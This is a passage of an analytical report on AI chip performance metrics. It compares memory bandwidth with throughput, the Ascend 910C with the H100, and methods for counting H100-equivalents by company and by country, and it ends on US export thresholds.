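Mixing number formats also affects price comparisons. The H100 cost about six times as much at launch as the P100 ($34,000 against $5,700), and Epoch AI calculates that it does 17 times as much computation per dollar. That figure is consistent with comparing the H100's 8-bit rate with the P100's 16-bit rate. Using FP16 for both, the gain is about ninefold, still a doubling roughly every two years. Prices are the weakest data in these series because large buyers negotiate privately. Del Sozzo's team found launch prices for only 68 of its 102 GPUs. Among the top performers, prices rose 23% a year.

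### The gap between throughput and memory

The 2023 study found that memory capacity and bandwidth each doubled every 4 years across all 47 accelerators (range 3 to 6 years for capacity and 3 to 5 for bandwidth). Memory has improved faster in the chips that matter most for AI. Among the 18 top performers in Del Sozzo's data, capacity and bandwidth each doubled about every 2.7 years, helped by high-bandwidth memory from 2016 onwards. Throughput still grew much faster, so FP16 operations per byte of bandwidth doubled every 2.6 years.

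The five chips from the worked example show when the gap opened. The last column is the number of bytes each chip can read in the time it takes to do 1,000 FP16 operations.

| Chip | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth | Bytes per 1,000 FP16 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 16 GB | 732 GB/s | 39 |
| V100 | 16 GB | 900 GB/s | 7.2 |
| A100 | 80 GB | 2,039 GB/s | 6.5 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 3.4 |
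| B200 | 192 GB | 8,000 GB/s | 3.6 |

Most of the fall in the ratio of bandwidth to throughput came in a single year, when Tensor Cores arrived. Over the last four chips, from the V100 to the B200, bandwidth doubled every 2.3 years and FP16 throughput every 1.6 years. The ratio only halved over that period, and it rose slightly between the H100 and the B200. A trend line that starts in 2016 therefore exaggerates how steadily the memory wall has grown. In a similar comparison starting from the A100, Patel and Singh find that throughput rose about sevenfold by the B200 and bandwidth about fourfold.

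Using a shorter format for both chips doesn't change the comparison much, because each number also takes fewer bytes to fetch. The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth widens when a designer speeds up only low-precision arithmetic. For example, the B300 can do about 56% more 4-bit operations per second than the B200 with about the same memory bandwidth.

A policy that tracks throughput alone will therefore overstate progress on jobs limited by memory. TPP rose 18-fold, from 2,000 for the V100 to 36,000 for the B200. The maximum speed at which a chip can generate text for a single user rose only about ninefold, in line with its memory bandwidth.

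The opposite error is a bigger problem for export controls. If a rule caps only TPP, manufacturers can keep improving the memory of the chips they can still sell. The H200 improved on the H100 this way. At the growth rate for top performers, chips with a fixed TPP could double their single-user text speed about every 2.7 years. For chips that need case-by-case review, BIS's January 2026 rule addresses this by limiting total DRAM bandwidth.

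A bandwidth limit covers only DRAM, so it misses chips that store the model's numbers in SRAM, the fast storage on the processor itself. According to Patel and Singh, the American company Groq builds a chip that reads a few hundred megabytes of SRAM at about 80,000 GB/s, ten times the B200's memory bandwidth. A chip that doesn't use DRAM would have a total DRAM bandwidth of zero under BIS's definition. Such chips hold so little data that a large model needs very many of them, so using them to get around a limit is expensive.

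Throughput can also understate what new chips do for customers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports a new index of inference performance that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total 8-bit throughput grew 2.6-fold.

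## Checking peak figures against delivered performance

No real job keeps all of a chip's arithmetic units busy for long. Utilisation is the share of peak throughput that a job achieves:

Utilisation = operations the job needed ÷ (number of chips × peak throughput × running time)

Suppose 1,000 H100s take ten days to run a job of 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP. At their FP16 peak they could have done 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, so utilisation is about 30%. Measured against the H100's FP8 peak, which is twice as high, utilisation is about 15%. A utilisation figure should therefore state the number format of the peak it is measured against. Someone estimating delivered compute from H100-equivalents, which count 8-bit operations, has to halve a utilisation rate that a developer calculated from the FP16 peak.

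### The roofline model

Memory is the most predictable cause of the shortfall. Under the roofline model described earlier, a job can run no faster than the lower of the chip's peak throughput and its memory bandwidth times the job's operations per byte read from memory. On a graph of speed against operations per byte, this limit rises with a slope equal to the bandwidth, then goes flat at the chip's peak. The two parts meet at the ridge point, which equals peak throughput divided by bandwidth. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) puts it at about 153 operations per byte for the A100 and 295 for the H100, both in FP16. Memory bandwidth limits jobs below the ridge point, so only jobs at or above it can reach the chip's peak.

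Huawei's Ascend 910C can go on the same graph. *Ascend to Science* (2026) lists 378.9 trillion FP16 operations per second and 1,600 GB/s of memory bandwidth for each of the chip's two dies, or 758 trillion and 3,200 GB/s in total. The throughput is slightly below the usual 780 to 800 trillion. Depending on which figure is used, the chip's TPP is between 77% and 81% of the H100's. With a peak of 780 trillion, its corner is at about 244 operations per byte.

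| Operations per byte | H100 (trillions/s) | Ascend 910C (trillions/s) | 910C as share of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (writing for one user) | 6.7 | 6.4 | 96% |
| 100 | 335 | 320 | 96% |
| 270 | 905 | 780 | 86% |
| 400 | 989 | 780 | 79% |

At 270 operations per byte of memory traffic, the H100 is limited by memory bandwidth, while the 910C has reached its peak compute throughput. *KernelSight-LM* (2026) gives this kind of difference as one reason why performance is hard to predict from one GPU generation to the next.

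The 910C should run at between 79% and 96% of the H100's speed in FP16, based on arithmetic and memory alone. A measured ratio well outside that range must have another cause, such as software, the links between chips or the number format.

### Idle time that the roofline leaves out

Chips in a large system wait for data from each other. In a mixture-of-experts model, each chip holds some of the experts and sends tokens to the chips that hold the others. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) discusses a DeepSeek program that does this exchange and the arithmetic at the same time. DeepSeek claims a theoretical speedup of 1.92 times, which implies that chips doing the exchange and the arithmetic in turn spend nearly half their time on communication.

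Software can reduce delivered performance even more. Epoch AI cites a test in which one GB300 rack generated 1,920 tokens per second per GPU with one serving program and 9,228 with another, at the same speed for each user. The rack's TPP was the same in both cases because the hardware was identical.

Chip failures reduce delivered performance mainly in large clusters. Suppose each chip fails once in five years and each failure stops the whole job for ten minutes. A job on 500 chips loses about 0.2% of its time, while a job on 50,000 chips has about 27 failures a day and loses 19%. Developers limit the lost time by regularly saving the model's state and restarting from the last copy, but saving also takes time.

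### Utilisation in large training runs

Developers rarely publish utilisation figures, and the clearest recent one for Chinese hardware is Huawei's. Cunningham (2026) reports in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Huawei achieved about 30% when it trained its Pangu Ultra model on roughly 6,000 Ascend chips, after tuning the run. This rate excludes time lost to failures and restarts. For much larger clusters, Cunningham assumes that the chips make progress between 40% and 75% of the time, which would lower utilisation over the whole run to between 12% and 23%. This estimate depends as much on the assumption as on the measured rate, and nobody has published data to check the assumption.

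The Chinese company Meituan provides a larger but less detailed case. In 2026 it said it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic chips, each with less than 80 GB of memory. That rules out the 910C and suggests the older 910B or a similar chip. Cunningham estimates that the run needed about 10^25 FLOP and 1.7 million chip-days, or 33 days on the full cluster. Each chip would then have averaged 68 trillion operations per second, about 21% of a 910B's usual peak rate. Cunningham used Huawei's 30% figure to estimate the chip-days, so LongCat doesn't confirm that figure.

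Meituan said that the run finished without reverting to an earlier saved copy, and that arranging the chips in groups of up to 48 machines with fast internal links raised throughput by roughly 30%. It did not disclose the run's duration, utilisation or failure rate. Huawei has separately claimed 70% fewer daily failures and 1.5 times better utilisation, without giving baselines.

### What MLPerf adds, and which chips it misses

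MLPerf's training times include every delay during the test. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that, in the June 2026 round, racks of GB300s trained up to 1.6 times as fast as the same number of GB200s. The GB300's TPP is about 1.4 times the GB200's, while its FP16 rate is almost the same. TPP therefore predicted this speedup better than the FP16 rate did, although "up to" means that NVIDIA chose its best result.

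The tests are very short. Nvidia's fastest DeepSeek-V3 benchmark result was 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GPUs, which its developer site lists as GB300s and its benchmark page lists as GB200s. The test used about 280 chip-hours. Cunningham estimates that LongCat took about 150,000 times as many. A two-minute run shows how well chips communicate but almost nothing about failures.

Nvidia, AMD and Intel submitted results to the MLPerf inference round of April 2026, but only Nvidia entered every test. AMD skipped the DeepSeek-R1 test and Google did not enter its current chip, according to Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) points out that the results are only partly comparable, because each company chose its own system sizes, models and scenarios. The round has no results for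 Huawei chips, so evidence about the Ascend has to come from elsewhere.

### The Ascend 910C at running models

The best-known estimate is that the 910C delivers 60% of the H100's inference performance. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* attributes this to testing by DeepSeek but doesn't describe a model, a batch size or a test method. An earlier Tom's Hardware article, *Huawei adds DeepSeek-optimized inference support for its Ascend AI GPUs*, quotes an X post in which Yuchen Jin gave the 60% as developers' experience and added that hand-written code would do better. The figure is therefore an informal impression from early 2025. If it was right, software and communication were making the 910C at least a quarter slower than its arithmetic and memory would allow.

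A few months later, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gave a much more detailed result of 6,688 prompt tokens and 1,943 output tokens per second for each 910C running DeepSeek-R1. The H100s in the LMSYS tests described earlier averaged 6,288 and 2,172 per chip on a closely related model, so the 910C reached 106% of the H100's speed for reading prompts and 89% for writing output. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* notes that Huawei wrote the paper with SiliconFlow, a Chinese start-up. Huawei tuned its own system carefully and compared it with other people's published results for Nvidia's.

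The 106% is also higher than the chip's arithmetic and memory can explain. CloudMatrix links 384 chips with a fast network, which helps a mixture-of-experts model, while an H100 server links eight. Less thoroughly tuned software on the H100s may explain the rest. The result is good evidence of what the 910C can do after expert work, but it does little to show that the chip beats the H100.

Most buyers will do less of that work. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes moving two projects from Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, to Huawei's, CANN. The 16-card Ascend system had ample memory and bandwidth between chips on paper, but the team ran into many failures and hard limits in the chip, its compiler and Huawei's add-on for serving models. Huawei's documentation rarely covered these problems. *MindVL* (2025) likewise found that directly adapting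 CUDA programs to Ascend was expensive and made the programs slower.

### Training on Ascend chips

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed its R2 model after persistent technical problems training it on Huawei's Ascend chips, and had then used Nvidia chips for training and Huawei's for inference. The account came from three sources, according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* adds, from the same report, that the team couldn't complete a successful run even with Huawei engineers on site. The many articles that repeat the story add no independent confirmation, so it rests on one newspaper's unnamed sources. It is specific, though, and fits Jin's earlier remark that reliability over long training runs was a critical weakness of Chinese chips.

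Part of the difficulty may be the number format. DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, according to Cunningham, and the 910C has no FP8 arithmetic. It can run a finished model by converting the weights to 8-bit integers, but training work designed for FP8 would have to use FP16. For that work, the 910C's peak is about 39% of the H100's, half the ratio of their TPP scores.

The evidence from 2026 is more favorable to Huawei. LongCat shows that a Chinese company can complete a very large training run on domestic chips. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April, and Reuters reported that some of its training ran on Ascend chips, though Huawei didn't specify which stage. Cunningham finds no proof that the chips were used for pre-training, the expensive first stage, and writes that DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important runs.

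The improvement is clearer for inference. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only Nvidia's software worked on the first day. When it released V4, Huawei's software also worked on the first day, on the new Ascend 950DT. Shan and colleagues report that Huawei chips have served part of DeepSeek's own traffic since then.

### Delivered speed beside TPP

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, which buys AI chips, reportedly told investors in a leaked conversation in July 2026 that 16,000 Huawei chips were equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia B-series GPUs. Cunningham modelled both systems and found this four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference but far too favourable to Huawei for training.

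| Comparison | Ratio of TPP | Delivered ratio | Basis of the delivered ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C to H100, inference | 0.79 | 0.60 | Developers' impression, early 2025 |
| 910C to H100, reading prompts | 0.79 | 1.06 | Huawei's test against published H100 results |
| 910C to H100, writing output | 0.79 | 0.89 | Huawei's test against published H100 results |
| GB300 to 950DT, inference | 6.8 | 2.9–3.3 | Cunningham's model |
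| GB300 to 950DT, training | 6.8 | 8–10 | Cunningham's model |
| GB300 to GB200, training | 1.4 | up to 1.6 | Nvidia's MLPerf results |

The 950DT does better at inference than its TPP suggests because the GB300 has only about twice the 950DT's memory capacity and bandwidth. The H20 showed the same pattern against the H100. Training uses more arithmetic per byte and requires chips to exchange updates constantly, so Nvidia's lead in training is larger than the TPP ratio. Cunningham's training figures depend heavily on Huawei's 30% utilisation rate, which comes from a single run.

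### Why regulators still use peak figures

Peak figures exist for nearly every chip. Reuther and colleagues built their survey on peak performance and peak power because those figures are the most effective for grouping chips by use. A regulator who relied on MLPerf would have found no results for Huawei's chips or Google's newest chip in the April 2026 round.

Unlike delivered performance, a peak figure also doesn't depend on which benchmark is used. Shan's team gives the example of speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses ahead and a large model accepts or rejects the guesses. If the large model accepts two of every three guesses on the benchmark but only one and a half on a customer's own text, the customer sees lower speeds on the same chip than the benchmark showed. A company could also stay under a limit on delivered performance by submitting a chip with poor software, then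 release better software after the sale.

Software improves quickly enough to make this a practical concern. On the day DeepSeek released V4 Pro, AMD's MI355X could generate only one or two tokens per second per user. It was slower than the H200, despite having about two and a half times the TPP. Within 26 days AMD's engineers had raised its throughput more than 100-fold, and it passed the H200 in some settings. A rating based on its first-day results would have been out of date within a month. Over about six weeks, Nvidia's B200 went from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt at a fixed speed per user, with no change in hardware.

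Huawei's software could improve in the same way. Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA but thinks it could become competitive, because export controls push Chinese developers onto Ascend chips and their work exposes problems that Huawei can fix. Unlike earlier Ascends, the Ascend 950 also supports CUDA's style of programming.

### When to apply a discount

An analyst checking a chip against an export limit should use the peak figure without a discount, since the law defines the limit in terms of peak performance. A discount makes sense when estimating what a group of chips can do now, and its size depends on the job.

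For training, the 910C's TPP probably needs a discount of about half relative to Nvidia's chips. The GB300 has 4.3 times the 910C's TPP, but Cunningham estimates that it delivers eight to ten times the training throughput. The same calculation gives a discount of 15% to 30% for the 950DT, which supports FP8, unlike the 910C.

For inference on the 910C, a discount of 0 to 25% is defensible, with the higher figure for buyers who lack expert programmers. The 950DT needs no discount for inference, because TPP already understates its performance relative to the GB300. An analyst would do better to compare the two chips' memory bandwidth as well as their TPP, and expect relative performance to fall between the two ratios.

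These discounts compare one chip with another. Estimating how many operations a cluster will actually perform requires a separate utilisation rate, such as Epoch AI's range of 20% to 70% or the 12% to 23% that Cunningham's assumptions imply for very large Ascend clusters. An analyst who halves the Ascends' TPP and also gives them a lower utilisation rate than the Nvidia chips counts the same weakness twice.

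Any discount also needs a date. The 60% figure was an impression from early 2025, and Huawei's software has changed considerably since. For a forecast two or three years ahead, a range from today's discount to no discount is safer.

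## Adding up chips into a company's or country's total

Companies and countries own many kinds of chip, so adding them up requires a common unit. Most analysts use the H100-equivalent (H100e) introduced earlier:

Total H100e = sum over all chip models of (number of chips × dense 8-bit peak ÷ 1,979 trillion)

| Chip | Dense 8-bit peak (trillions/s) | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 0.15 |
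| Cambricon Siyuan 590 (China) | 512 | 0.26 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 560–800 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 0.32 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1,299 | 0.66 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,500–1,600 | 0.76–0.81 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,979 | 1 |
| Nvidia GB200, per GPU | about 5,000 | 2.53 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17,500 | 8.8 |

Ten thousand each of H100s, GB200 GPUs and H20s make 36,800 H100e, and more than two-thirds of that comes from the GB200s.

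Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, uses 8-bit rates because AI companies now run and train many models in 8-bit formats. Using TPP instead would usually give the same ratio between two chips. The 8-bit rates of the A100 and the 910C overstate their performance when training in FP8, because those rates are for whole numbers only.

Few companies publish how many chips they have, so analysts work backwards from sales revenue, electrical power or spending on rented chips.

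### From sales revenue and prices

Number of chips = revenue from a chip model ÷ its average price

Nvidia reports its revenue from computing products every quarter. This revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. To estimate how many chips of each model were sold, Epoch AI removes 1% to 4% for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models using executives' remarks on earnings calls, and divides each model's share by its estimated price.

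Price is the main source of error in estimating Nvidia's chip sales from revenue. Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion in revenue to the same chips. That would be 5 million chips at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at $30,000, much closer to Huang's count. The extra revenue per chip may come partly from servers, since Nvidia sells some GPUs in complete machines.

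Blackwell prices are less certain. Epoch AI uses a range of $33,000 to $42,000 for each GPU in a GB200 system, so $10 billion of sales could represent 238,000 to 303,000 GPUs, or roughly 600,000 to 770,000 H100e.

Huang's disclosures also provide a check on the whole method. Through October 2025, Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China, while Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. In H100e, the model's total is about 7% too low. Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwell GPUs because he counted the two dies in each GPU separately. An analyst who read that figure as 6 million whole GPUs would overstate the total by 7.6 million H100e.

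Google doesn't sell most of its TPUs, so there is no sales revenue to start from. It buys them from Broadcom, which oversees their manufacture. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of it to Google. Epoch AI then estimates the price of each TPU by adding Broadcom's profit to the estimated manufacturing cost. This gives about $12,000 for the TPU v7, the newest model in the data, but one research firm puts the price at $8,000.

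For TPUs, the mix of models matters even more than the price. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about how quickly Google had switched to newer generations, which raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by 5% and of their computing power by 36%.

A direct disclosure can change an estimate even more. Epoch AI had inferred from the size of Amazon's data centres that the company had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. Amazon then announced 1.4 million, and Epoch AI cut its estimate by about 700,000 H100e.

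### From electrical power

H100e = IT power ÷ IT power per chip × H100e per chip

OpenAI has disclosed its computing capacity as electrical power. It had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in December 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. Dividing the last figure by the IT power per chip from the earlier section on power gives these totals:

| Assumption | IT power per chip | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
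| Every chip is an H100 | 1,453 W | 1.31 million | 1.31 million |
| Every chip is a GB200 GPU | 2,090 W | 0.91 million | 2.30 million |
| Epoch AI's mixture | varies | varies | 1.74 million |

The mix of chips depends on when OpenAI added its power. If the 0.6 GW it had at the end of 2024 powered only H100s, it had 413,000 H100e. If two-thirds of the 1.3 GW it added in 2025 went to GB200s and the rest to H100s, it added 1.35 million H100e, for a total of 1.76 million.

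Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's total more carefully, by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, with a delay of half a quarter to two quarters before the chips were running. A longer delay means fewer Blackwell chips and a lower total. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100e, which is almost as wide as the gap between the totals calculated by assuming all H100s and all GB200s.

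Besides the mix of chips, the main source of error is uncertainty about what "1.9 GW" means. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that it means IT power. If it means whole-site power, dividing by a PUE of 1.1 to 1.7 would lower the estimate to about 1.0–1.6 million H100e. Dividing 1.9 GW by the H100's own 700 W would cause a larger error in the other direction, giving 2.7 million.

The power figure for Anthropic is in doubt because it comes from a competitor. In a memo to investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Anthropic uses Amazon and Google chips as well as Nvidia's, so Epoch AI applies a blended rate of 865 H100e per megawatt, which gives a total of 1.19 million H100e. Raising the assumed share of Amazon chips from 20% to 80% lowers that total by only 15%.

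Applying Nvidia's efficiency to a Chinese site would cause a larger error. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e on 170 MW of IT power, or about 480 per megawatt. GB200s would provide about 1,210 per megawatt, so an analyst who assumed the site used them would overstate its capacity by a factor of 2.5.

### From spending on rented chips

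H100e = yearly rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e per hour × 8,760 hours)

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and news reports have given their yearly cloud bills. According to The Information, Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Because spending was rising, Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2024 Anthropic was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year. At $1.95 per H100e per hour, that pays for about 209,000 H100e. Using the 2024 total instead gives about 146,000, which is closer to an average for the year.

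The rental price is the other main source of error. The same spending would pay for 272,000 H100e at $1.50 an hour and 163,000 at $2.50. Large customers negotiate discounts on long contracts, so they may pay less than published hourly prices. A cloud bill can also include things other than chips.

For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the spending method gives 1.64 million H100e, within 6% of the power method. The two methods agree less closely for the end of 2024, when spending gives 506,000 and power gives 384,000. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because OpenAI disclosed its power at the end of each year, whereas an analyst has to infer a year-end spending rate from yearly totals.

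Spending and power also give conflicting evidence for Anthropic. In 2025 it spent 42% as much as OpenAI on computing but had about 75% as much power at the end of the year, if OpenAI's memo was right. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year or paid less for them, or the memo may have overstated Anthropic's power.

### Company totals

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates of what five AI developers were using in December 2025:

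| Developer | H100e (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that the order of the top two could easily be reversed. DeepMind's interval is the widest because Google also uses its chips for advertising, search and cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100e, that 69% of them were running, and that DeepMind could use 46% of those. DeepMind's share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

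Lists of chip owners and lists of chip users can assign the same chip to different companies. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Much of what OpenAI uses belongs to Microsoft or Oracle, so adding OpenAI's total to theirs would count those chips twice. Epoch AI also counted chips twice in its ownership data until April 2026, because it did not subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category for other owners. The error inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%.

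### The global total

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the world's AI chips totaled more than 15 million H100e. At their rated power, they would draw over 10 GW, not counting servers or cooling. The total had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

*Largest AI Data Center*, a copy of an Epoch AI analysis, gives the latest dated total, 20.2 million H100e on 31 March 2026. Some of the increase since January reflects data that wasn't available then, because the Nvidia revenue data in Epoch AI's model ended in October 2025.

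Growth has slowed since the surge of 2023. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. The installed total grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If it kept growing at that pace after March, it would have reached about 38 million H100e by the end of November, or 45 million at the older rate of 3.3-fold a year. The slowdown may be temporary, because Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

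Counting data centres is a separate check, but it covers only some of the chips. In March, the sites that Epoch AI tracks with satellite images and permits held 5.2 million H100e, or 26% of the total. By September, Epoch AI was tracking 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's capacity, according to its *AI data centers*.

### National totals

A country's total can mean the chips inside its borders or the chips its companies own or use. Epoch AI uses customs records and domestic production to estimate the chips inside each country's borders. It estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

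Ten per cent of the March total would be about 2 million H100e. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that two separate studies each estimated China's total at about 2.8 million. Their agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident in this figure only to within a factor of ten. The biggest unknowns are how many chips smugglers have brought in and how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad.

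Lists of known data centres are less complete for China than for most countries because little information is public. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used Epoch AI's list of clusters, included only verified Chinese systems and warned that the result was a lower bound. They left China out of their chart of planned projects.

### How many chips Huawei made in 2025

Huawei doesn't publish its sales of AI chips, and estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four. The table converts each estimate to H100e, at 0.35 per 910B and 0.77 per 910C, the averages Epoch AI uses.

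| Estimate | 910B | 910C | Total chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | not specified | not specified | 200,000 | 70,000–155,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | about 390,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | about 560,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | about 530,000 |

Bernstein and SemiAnalysis estimate similar numbers of chips, but SemiAnalysis gets a total over 40% higher in H100e because it assumes more of the chips are the newer model.

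Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Until recently Huawei could get processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from abroad, and analysts would count a chip assembled from those parts as Huawei output. If so, both numbers could be right. The analysts' number would better reflect how much computing power China gained in 2025, and the Commerce Department's how much Huawei can make once its foreign parts run out. But Epoch AI's explanation is only a guess, and the department runs export controls, which gives it a reason to favor a low number.

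The difference matters for the argument over selling American chips to China. Refusing to sell leaves Chinese developers short of computing power if Huawei can make very few chips, but if it can make many, refusing may mostly shift customers from Nvidia to Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. Nvidia sold at least 6 million H100e in 2025, and at 2.5-fold annual growth it would sell about 38 million in 2027. If the starting point is Huawei's 2025 output, a hundredfold increase would give 7 to 15 million H100e using the Commerce Department's number, which supports the claim, but 53 million using Epoch AI's, which is more than Nvidia's projected sales.

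Huawei is very unlikely to grow that fast, so its position is much weaker than this arithmetic suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and still 11 times as much in 2028.

The Council on Foreign Relations' case against selling the H200 holds up under either estimate of Huawei's 2025 output. The Council considers a scenario in which the United States exports 3 million H200s in 2026, equal to 3 million H100e. That is nearly six times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output and about twenty times the highest reading of the Commerce Department's estimate.

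### Official totals and targets

Governments often state their computing capacity in exaFLOP/s, or EFLOPS (10^18 operations per second). The number of chips such a figure represents can differ by a factor of more than 50 depending on the number format. The table shows how many H100s two national targets would require under different readings.

| Rate counted for each H100 | Trillions/s | H100s in 300 exaFLOP/s | H100s in 420 exaFLOP/s |
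|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary cores | 67 | 4.5 million | 6.3 million |
| 32-bit, Tensor Cores (TF32) | 494.5 | 607,000 | 849,000 |
| FP16, dense | 989.5 | 303,000 | 424,000 |
| FP8, dense | 1,979 | 152,000 | 212,000 |
| FP8, sparse | 3,958 | 76,000 | 106,000 |

China's target was 300 exaFLOP/s by 2025. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) gives the format as FP32. Dividing the target by the H100's FP8 rate would wrongly give the equivalent of 152,000 H100s. In FP32, the target is equivalent to at least 607,000 H100s, or 4.5 million if officials count only ordinary cores. It also covers more than AI chips, because the national programme behind it, which moves computing work from eastern to western China, includes supercomputing centres and hundreds of large general-purpose data centres. The target therefore can't be converted into H100e without knowing what equipment officials counted.

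Britain aims to provide researchers with 420 "AI exaFLOP/s" of computing capacity by 2030, twenty times what it had in 2025. Most of the 2025 capacity was Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips and an advertised 21 exaFLOP/s. That is about 3,850 trillion operations per second per chip, close to the sparse FP8 rate of the H100, a GPU of the same generation. If the 2030 target also counts sparse FP8 operations, it equals about 106,000 H100s.

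Measured in H100s, the British target is at most about a sixth as large as the Chinese one, although it looks 40% larger. The targets also differ in scope, since Britain's leaves out private data centres. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was using about 16 times as much computing power as Britain plans to offer its researchers in 2030.

### What every total omits

No total includes every chip. Epoch AI leaves out the chips Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, Intel's Gaudi, and chips from start-ups such as Cerebras. It thinks these make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It also leaves out gaming cards.

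H100e doesn't count memory, so an H200 is worth 1, the same as an H100. A GB300 GPU is worth about 2.5, but Epoch AI's inference index, described earlier, rates it at eight times the H200 for running AI agents with long stored conversations. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Blackwell chips provided 73% of the world's capacity by that index in mid-2026, but only 50% of its peak 8-bit throughput. The index is also theoretical, and when Epoch AI tested a GB300 on the model Kimi K3, the chip achieved about half the predicted throughput.

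Epoch AI doesn't subtract failed or retired chips. This hardly affects the world total yet, because most chips are new. According to Epoch AI's quarterly sales table, Nvidia sold about 700,000 A100s in 2022, equal to 221,000 H100e. Subtracting all of them would lower the March 2026 total by about 1%. The percentage error would be larger for a country that had bought few chips since 2022.

Delays before installation matter more, because when sales are growing quickly, even a short delay leaves a large share of the total idle. Epoch AI counts chips when the buyer receives them, and they can then wait weeks or months for power, cooling or assembly. It estimates that 69% of Google's chips were running at the end of 2025, which implies that about 1.5 million H100e were not. The rental company CoreWeave used to take about three months to install new hardware but had cut this to weeks by late 2025.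 Early GB200 racks took longer because of overheating problems.

Smuggling makes national totals wrong but barely affects the world total, because Nvidia's revenue includes a chip wherever it ends up. Customs records may still list a chip in Malaysia or Singapore after someone has moved it to China. Epoch AI added an estimate of smuggled Nvidia chips to its ownership data in April 2026. The estimate covers only hardware that entered China, so it excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

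## Setting an export threshold for a single chip

A government can try to slow the growth of another country's total computing power by limiting which chips its own companies sell there. Officials choose one or more figures from the chip's data sheet and set a threshold for each. Chip designers then work out what they can still sell. BIS and Nvidia have gone through this cycle several times since October 2022.

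### October 2022: throughput and links between chips

BIS set its first limits for AI chips in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

- a throughput score of at least 4,800, calculated much like today's TPP
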